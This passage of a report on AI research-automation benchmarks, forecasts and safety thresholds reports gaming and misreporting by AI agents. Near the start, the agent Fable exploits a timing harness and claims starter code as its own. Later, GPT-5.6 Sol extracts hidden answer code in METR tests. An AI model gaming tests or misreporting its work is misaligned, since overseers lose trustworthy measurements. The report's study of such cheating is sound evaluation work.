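Its main idea was to start training on images shrunk from 32 pixels wide to 24, then switch to full size later. Training then took slightly more passes over the data, but the early passes needed much less computation. Researchers had long used this technique on larger images, but it did not appear in the public records for this contest. Four of Fable's five attempts used it, so the idea did not come from one lucky run.

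Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the same record. Both considered shrinking the pictures, but neither tried it. In one attempt, Opus listed the idea and then wrongly assumed that an existing fast solution already used it.

The timing program that Fable worked with had credited it with a 22 percent improvement, far more than the real one. Fable prepared the altered pictures before the clock started. It also resubmitted programs, hoping to get a faster machine, and added a 60-second untimed pause so that the processor could cool down. In its notes, Fable distinguished the pause and the resubmissions from its "genuine" speedups. In another attempt, it described parts of the starting code as its own work. People had to remove the shortcuts and time the program again to measure Fable's real improvement.

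### Where the gains are uneven

Agents do not beat experts on every fixed goal. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) compares 11 agents with human-built software on six tasks, including several stages in building a language model. Perplexity, in the first row, measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

| Task | Human-built reference | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (perplexity, lower is better) | 14.17 | 12.77 | 13.33 |
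| Mid-training (score) | 0.175 | 0.319 | 0.178 |
| Post-training (score) | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.530 |
| Running the model for users (dollars earned per GPU-hour) | 8.18 | 11.52 | 9.70 |

Post-training, which InnovationEval also tested, is the only row in which no agent beat the reference, though three came close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Weaker agents often failed outright. Six of the 11 agents scored zero on the task of writing software that runs a model for users.

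*RSI-Atlas* (2026) reports a lower success rate than REE. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each made 20 submissions, and 24 of the 40 improved on the starting point. Four of the other 16 had no comparable starting value. The agents reduced resource use in 16 of 18 cases but raised quality in only 8 of 18. Reducing resource use may be easier because an agent can keep the original method and remove waste, while raising quality more often requires a different method. The two agents also did well on different tasks. On one task, with only 40 labeled examples, Opus reached 76 percent and Astra 34 percent. On another, Astra made a piece of code three times as fast, while Opus made no improvement.

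### What the goal and the starting code supply

A fixed-goal task is closer to original research than replication is, because the agent has to find the method. In another respect it can be easier than replication:

| What the agent receives | Replication from a paper | Fixed-goal task | Shadow evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A method | Yes | No | No |
| A measure of success | The published results | A score | No |
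| Working code | No | Usually | Only what is public |

An agent on REE starts with a working program, so it can change one part, check the score and undo the change if the score falls. An agent replicating a paper has to build the program from an incomplete description, and may have to get a dozen pieces right before it sees any meaningful result. The same agent could therefore do well on REE and badly on a replication test.

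Bespoke Labs measured how much it helps agents to know what works. The team condensed the lessons of earlier attempts into a one-sentence hint and gave it to agents at the start of a short run. On 22 tasks, the hint raised Claude Opus 5's average reward from 0.441 to 0.547. A much longer run without the hint reached 0.592, so the hint provided about 70 percent of the longer run's gain (0.106/0.151). A published paper gives a replicator the same kind of information, but an agent in a fixed-goal task has to find it. Opus found most of it when it had longer to search.

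The score also gives agents a reason to continue. In the shadow evaluations, agents left most of their money unspent. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which asked agents to extend published papers in new directions, found that they often stopped without a complete submission. On AutoResearchExam, by contrast, more than three-quarters of the runs by three of the models were still improving after 12 hours. Extra time also helped the system in *Pro² Agent* (2026), which won medals in 70.7 percent of 75 past data-science competitions with 24 hours per competition and in 76.0 percent with 48. The competitions are public, so the models may remember some of the solutions, but memory alone would not explain the gain from a second day.

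None of these tests requires the agent to choose the research question. The Chinese outlet DoNews describes a blind comparison in political economy that measured this skill separately, using Jim Snyder's published research as the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra's study designs beat Snyder's 93 percent of the time. But when the comparison was about which questions were worth studying, no OpenAI model won more than half the time, and only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did clearly better than Snyder. One scholar in one field is a narrow standard, but the result suggests that a model can become excellent at answering questions without improving much at choosing them.

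### Whether a new combination is an original idea

Xuan acknowledges that the winning solutions on REE mostly tailor or combine established methods. Fable's idea of shrinking the pictures also came from elsewhere in the same field. These results show little originality if originality means inventing a new component.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the objection more precise in *InnoGym*. They measure a solution by its performance gain, which is its score minus the best known score, and by its novelty, which is its distance from the most similar known solution. A breakthrough is high on both. A solution with a large gain but little novelty is a "performance innovation", and most of the wins on REE seem to belong in this group. The 2025 agents that the team tested, by contrast, came up with some novel approaches but couldn't make them work reliably enough to improve the score.

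The definition of novelty does not settle how to treat combinations. A program that joins two very different methods may be far from both, and would then count as novel even though every part is familiar. *InnoGym* uses an AI judge to measure the distance between methods, so the result also depends on how that judge measures it.

Defenders of the agents reply that much human research also combines existing components. For example, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on a set of abstract puzzles while running on limited hardware. The system removes parts of a large network, stores the rest at low precision, retrains it to recover lost accuracy and drafts text with a faster model. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. SDPO was a small change to an existing method,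 and the human experts on TasteVal did not invent new components either.

The reply is right that a combination can be original research, since someone still has to pick the useful combination from a huge number of useless ones and show that it works. But it overstates how much agents innovate compared with people. In the study of 936 agents, human conference papers introduced something new far more often than the agents' studies did.

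How much an agent changes the existing method also matters. Bespoke Labs had a model classify 200 rounds of work by each agent. GPT-5.6 Sol only adjusted the settings of an existing method in 55.5 percent of its rounds, compared with 7 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, which usually tried a different method or made a substantive fix. An agent that spends most of its time adjusting settings is doing useful engineering but little ideation. Persistence does not seem to explain success, since models that submitted more often did not score higher on average.

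Agents can often find better methods than experts have published when a score separates good ideas from bad ones, so low estimates of AI's originality need some qualification. There is much less evidence that agents can produce an idea like Muon, which proved useful far beyond the contest it came from.

### Proofs that nobody had

Mathematics offers stronger examples of original results. The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 solve problems across the subject, as Palazzolo reports in *How OpenAI Beat Math*. Nobody had found these answers, or the earlier Navier–Stokes solution, before AI did, so it cannot have copied them. But people had posed the famous problems and decided that they mattered, in some cases generations ago. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems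 but objected that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A proof can settle a question without giving mathematicians the concepts they hoped to gain from it.

*TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that a world expert could typically solve in a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 98 percent of the answers right, for under $3 each. Yet agents have not led any breakthroughs in the field, and Raju discusses why. One possible reason is that physicists often have to decide what to calculate, whereas mathematics has a long list of famous questions whose answers would immediately count as breakthroughs. Another is that a day's calculation is a much smaller task than a breakthrough.

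The proofs also refute the broadest version of the claim that original research requires replication skill, because a mathematician can prove a new theorem without rebuilding an experiment. The closest equivalent in mathematics would be reconstructing a published proof from an outline. There is no reason to think OpenAI's model is bad at that, despite GPT-6 Astra's low score on the device simulations in PaperBenchX.

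New machine-learning methods usually have to be tested in experiments. The agents on REE did not need to rebuild a paper, so improving on somebody else's work does not always require the ability to reconstruct it from a description. They did need most of the other skills that replication tests, such as writing code, running it and finding out why a result is wrong. In *RSI-Atlas*, Opus 5 improved on five of the cost-cutting tasks by itself, and on two more only after repairs to its code.

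## What forecasters may conclude from replication scores

Agents can beat expert solutions when they have a score to raise, but the same kind of agent can choose poor evidence when the question is open. Anyone forecasting when AI will do AI research has to decide how much raising a score and choosing good evidence each matter. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes these decisions explicit in a published forecasting model, which it has revised several times.

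### Coding, computing power and taste as separate inputs

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats progress in AI software as the result of many experiments. Better coding lets a company turn ideas into working experiments faster, computing power limits how many it can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one.

Suppose a company's computers can run 100 experiments a month, but its staff can code only 50. AI that doubles the speed of coding raises the number to 100, and after that faster coding adds nothing until the company buys more computers. If better research taste then makes the average experiment twice as valuable, the company learns twice as much from the same 100. The change is less abrupt in the AI Futures Model, but improvements in coding still matter less as computing power runs short, and the model's fastest scenarios depend mostly on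 taste.

The forecast has three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher's research taste and can therefore do all of the company's AI research. The length of the second stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste is at the start, and how fast that taste improves. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers.

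The forecast published with *AI 2027* did not include computing power for experiments as a separate input. Adding it delayed the predicted arrival of superhuman coding by about a year. Other corrections, the largest of which reduced the expected benefit from partly automated research, added about four more years. With the model's central estimates, the predicted date moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

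A replication score could help forecasters estimate the first input, coding ability, because an agent that rebuilds a paper turns a description into working experiments, as an automated coder would for a researcher with an idea. The score doesn't measure how many computers a company has, and it measures only a little of the agent's research taste, such as whether it can scale down an experiment sensibly.

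The AI Futures Project nevertheless uses other measures of coding. It began with METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. METR's best-known figures are for 50 percent reliability, but the AI Futures Model uses those for 80 percent. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI, and AI companies' revenue. It prefers uplift because nobody knows what time horizon would mean that coding is fully automated.

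A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months. That gives May 2028. The answer is sensitive to each number:

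| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Months to full automation of coding | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 | April 2030 |

The 3.5 months come from Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift. A replication score could not replace any of these numbers, because it measures how much of a paper an agent rebuilds alone, not how much faster a programmer works. But it could expose a mistake in them. For example, if survey respondents reported a twentyfold uplift while agents still could not get the code for ordinary papers to run, the reported uplift would probably be wrong.

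Research taste has separate parameters, including how much more valuable the best researchers' experiments are than a typical researcher's. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, raised his estimate of this ratio from 3.7 to 4 in August, along with his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. He cited preliminary results from a forthcoming test of research taste by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 was about level with human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

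The largest revision came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before had the most influence on the new forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the probability of that had been less than 4 percent.

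They checked the new date in several ways, none of which uses a replication score. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027.

The February date depends on an uncertain inference about AI's research taste, which nobody measured directly. In a typical run that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. If more of the acceleration came from extra computers, as Tadepalli argues, or if fast coding helped more than the model assumes, the same observation would imply less taste. Lifland and colleagues describe their analysis of why the model was wrong as highly preliminary.

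In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the evidence clearly suggests that full automation of AI research will come sooner. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power does not rule out a shortage later.

### What a high or low score does to the odds

A forecaster can work out how far a score should change an estimate by asking how often agents without research ability would also score high. Suppose that, before the test, the probability that an agent can do original research is 10 percent, and that 90 percent of agents that can do it would score high on replication. In a group of 1,000 such agents, 100 can do original research and 900 cannot. The result depends on the 900:

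| | Half of the incapable agents score high | 5 percent of the incapable agents score high |
|---|---|---|
| Capable agents with a high score | 90 | 90 |
| Incapable agents with a high score | 450 | 45 |
| Probability of research ability after a high score | 90/540 = 17% | 90/135 = 67% |
| Capable agents with a low score | 10 | 10 |
| Incapable agents with a low score | 450 | 855 |
| Probability of research ability after a low score | 10/460 = 2% | 10/865 = 1% |

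In the first case, a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. A high score multiplies the initial 1-to-9 odds of research ability by only 1.8 (0.9/0.5), because high scores are common in both groups. A low score divides them by 5 (0.5/0.1), because capable agents rarely score low. In the second case, a high score is stronger evidence, since it multiplies the odds by 18 (0.9/0.05), while a low score divides them by 9.5 (0.95/0.1). If 90 percent of capable agents score high, a low score is the stronger evidence when between 10 and 90 percent of incapable agents also score high.

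Nobody has measured that percentage. The shadow evaluations, in which an agent did the engineering well but experts rejected its research, suggest that it is well above 5%. Contamination and training agents on replication would probably both raise it further, because either can improve the score without improving research ability.

A low score is informative only if the test gives a capable agent a fair chance. If 60 percent of capable agents scored high instead of 90, and half of the incapable ones still did, a low score would reduce the estimated chance that an agent is capable only from 10 to about 8 percent (40/490). This is realistic, since o1's PaperBench score nearly doubled with different instructions. A machine-learning agent could also fail PaperBenchX because it knows too little about antennas.

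Whether agents or experts score higher can depend on the time limit. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues compared agents with 61 human experts on seven research engineering problems. They reasoned that agents that do much worse than experts with the same resources probably cannot automate the experts' work. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts the experts scored twice as high as the agents. A forecaster who saw only the two-hour results would have missed the 32-hour gap, which is the evidence that the agents probably could not automate the work.

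A second replication benchmark adds less evidence than the first. If two high scores were independent evidence, each multiplying the odds by 1.8, they would raise the estimate from 10 percent to 26. But an agent that does well on one replication test is likely to do well on the next for the same reasons, so the second score may barely raise the estimate above the 17 percent that the first one gives.

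A result on an open question would add much more evidence. Suppose, among agents with high replication scores, experts who don't know the author would accept a paper from 60 percent of those capable of original research and 5 percent of those that aren't. One accepted paper would then raise the estimated probability that an agent is capable from 17 percent to 71 percent. These figures assume each agent submits a single paper, not the best of many.

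### Delegated work, faster research, full automation and dates

The further a conclusion is from the test itself, the more other evidence it needs:

| Conclusion | What a high replication score adds | What a forecaster still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can delegate engineering to the agent | Direct evidence, if the papers are new to the model | Reliability on each kind of task; cost per success |
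| Research will go faster | Evidence about the part of the work that AI could take over | The size of that part; time spent checking; computing power |
| AI can do all the research | A reason not to rule it out | Good results on open questions, including questions the agent chose |
| It will happen by a certain date | One point on a trend | The level that counts as success; how fast scores, computing power and taste are growing |

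Even for delegated engineering, an average can hide large differences between kinds of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. If a project consisted of five tasks, each with an independent 46 percent chance of success, the agent would finish all five unaided only 2 percent of the time.

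Cost also matters. If each attempt costs $500 and one in four succeeds, each success costs $2,000, plus the cost of checking all four attempts. According to Udinmwen, some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. That may be worthwhile at a leading AI company, but a benchmark score alone does not show whether it is.

Real work may also be much harder for agents than test tasks of the same length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with the lengths of tasks agents complete inside AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may reflect the choice of tasks, since employees decide what to delegate and may keep the easiest jobs for themselves or hand over the most tedious. The gap is still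 too large for a forecaster to assume that success on tidy tasks carries over to real work.

Naam's comparison is a stronger argument against early full automation than against a speed-up, because agents that need occasional correction can still save researchers a lot of time.

When AI will reach a given level is the hardest conclusion to support, because equal steps on a scale may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. PaperBench probably has a similar problem, because the early points come mostly from code and the last ones require correct results.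 Forecasters should therefore not extrapolate linearly from the early scores.

A forecast's structure can matter more than any score. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and does not rely on full automation of coding or superhuman taste. It predicts that more than 99 percent of AI research will be automated in late 2032. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast is about five years earlier, and they had nine more months of evidence, including METR's estimate for Anthropic. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but a company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast because it is partly a statement of ambition.

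### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

The PaperBench paper suggests using the benchmark in safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies define abilities that would call for stronger precautions. These frameworks set their AI research thresholds by how much work AI could replace or how much it speeds up progress. A replication score can therefore support, but not settle, a judgment that a model has crossed a threshold.

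OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

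Replication is most relevant to the High threshold, because rebuilding a described experiment is typical work for a research engineer. OpenAI included PaperBench among its self-improvement tests for GPT-5 in August 2025, along with several tests of software engineering. For the Critical threshold, a high score would be weak evidence that the model was a superhuman scientist.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had an acceleration threshold, for AI that makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and a separate automation threshold, for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. If the test was fair, a low replication score is good evidence that an AI has not reached the automation threshold, because a research team has to be able to carry out experiments. It is much weaker evidence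 that the AI has not reached the acceleration threshold, because people can correct an agent that would fail on its own.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a lower threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one for dramatically faster progress. The company's current acceleration threshold is met if it either observes the speed-up or expects it. On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

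Anthropic's announcement is therefore partly a forecast. Replication tests of its current models could not confirm or refute the forecast, though a series of such tests might show whether the expected improvement was plausible. Outsiders also have little to check the forecast against, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Why research ability is getting harder to measure

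METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how little a single number can mean once an agent starts to exploit the test. METR counts it as cheating when a model takes advantage of a bug or uses a forbidden strategy, and it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon, at 50 percent reliability, depended on how METR treated such attempts:

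| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Replication scores can be unreliable in the same way. An agent that copies the expected figures into its output might pass a careless judge, and an evaluator who gives it zero still doesn't know whether it could have done the experiment.

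Harder tests are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding design costs. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027, just when forecasters needed to know whether those horizons were rising rapidly.

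By November 2026, METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours if the answers were checkable. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization.

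Models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing useful tests is real research in METR's field, and its staff are well placed to judge it, although a small group of judges may share the same preferences. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well, so the failure may not last.

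Replication falls between these two kinds of task because the published results make it partly checkable, but a judge still has to decide whether an incomplete or smaller experiment is faithful to the paper. As agents improve, the easy checks no longer distinguish between them, and the evaluation depends more on that judgment.

### Measures taken from real research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 ways to track the automation of AI research. The first is performance on research tasks, which includes replication tests. They warn that such scores can show that automation is getting closer but not "how far away we are". Real research has vaguer goals, longer projects and messier feedback than these tests, and most of it now involves people and AI working together.

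One alternative is to compare people working alone, AI working alone and mixed teams on the same tasks. If the mixed teams do best, people are still adding something. Chan and colleagues point out that the gap depends on how skilled the people are and which tasks the experimenters choose, so a study has to report both.

METR has tried a version that avoids asking anyone to work without AI, which many programmers now refuse to do. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times (8/4.4). This measures the gain from one model to the next, which is useful for following a trend, but it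 doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. The task also had a clear score, so the pilot is weak evidence about open questions.

Companies can also learn from their own records. In November 2026 OpenAI published measures of how much its staff use agents, how researchers divide their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. Chan and colleagues would add the number of researchers, the share of spending that goes to computers instead of people, and how computing power is divided among activities. If agents were replacing researchers rather than just assisting them, a company might hire fewer people while its research output grew. But it might also hire fewer because it was short of money, so several measures together are more informative than one.

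Two of the proposed measures address the decisions that replication leaves out. Companies could survey how often AI influences major choices, such as which research to pursue or whether to start a large training run. They could also list the actions that AI may take without human approval. A company that let agents choose and launch large experiments would have delegated some decisions that require research taste, but this wouldn't show that it was right to do so. Chan and colleagues recommend also tracking defects in the agents' work, because a rise in both delegation and defects would be a warning sign.

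Outsiders will see little of this unless companies publish it. Chan and colleagues expect developers to share strong benchmark results readily and perhaps leave out weak ones. They suggest that governments collect the more sensitive measures confidentially and release industry-wide totals.
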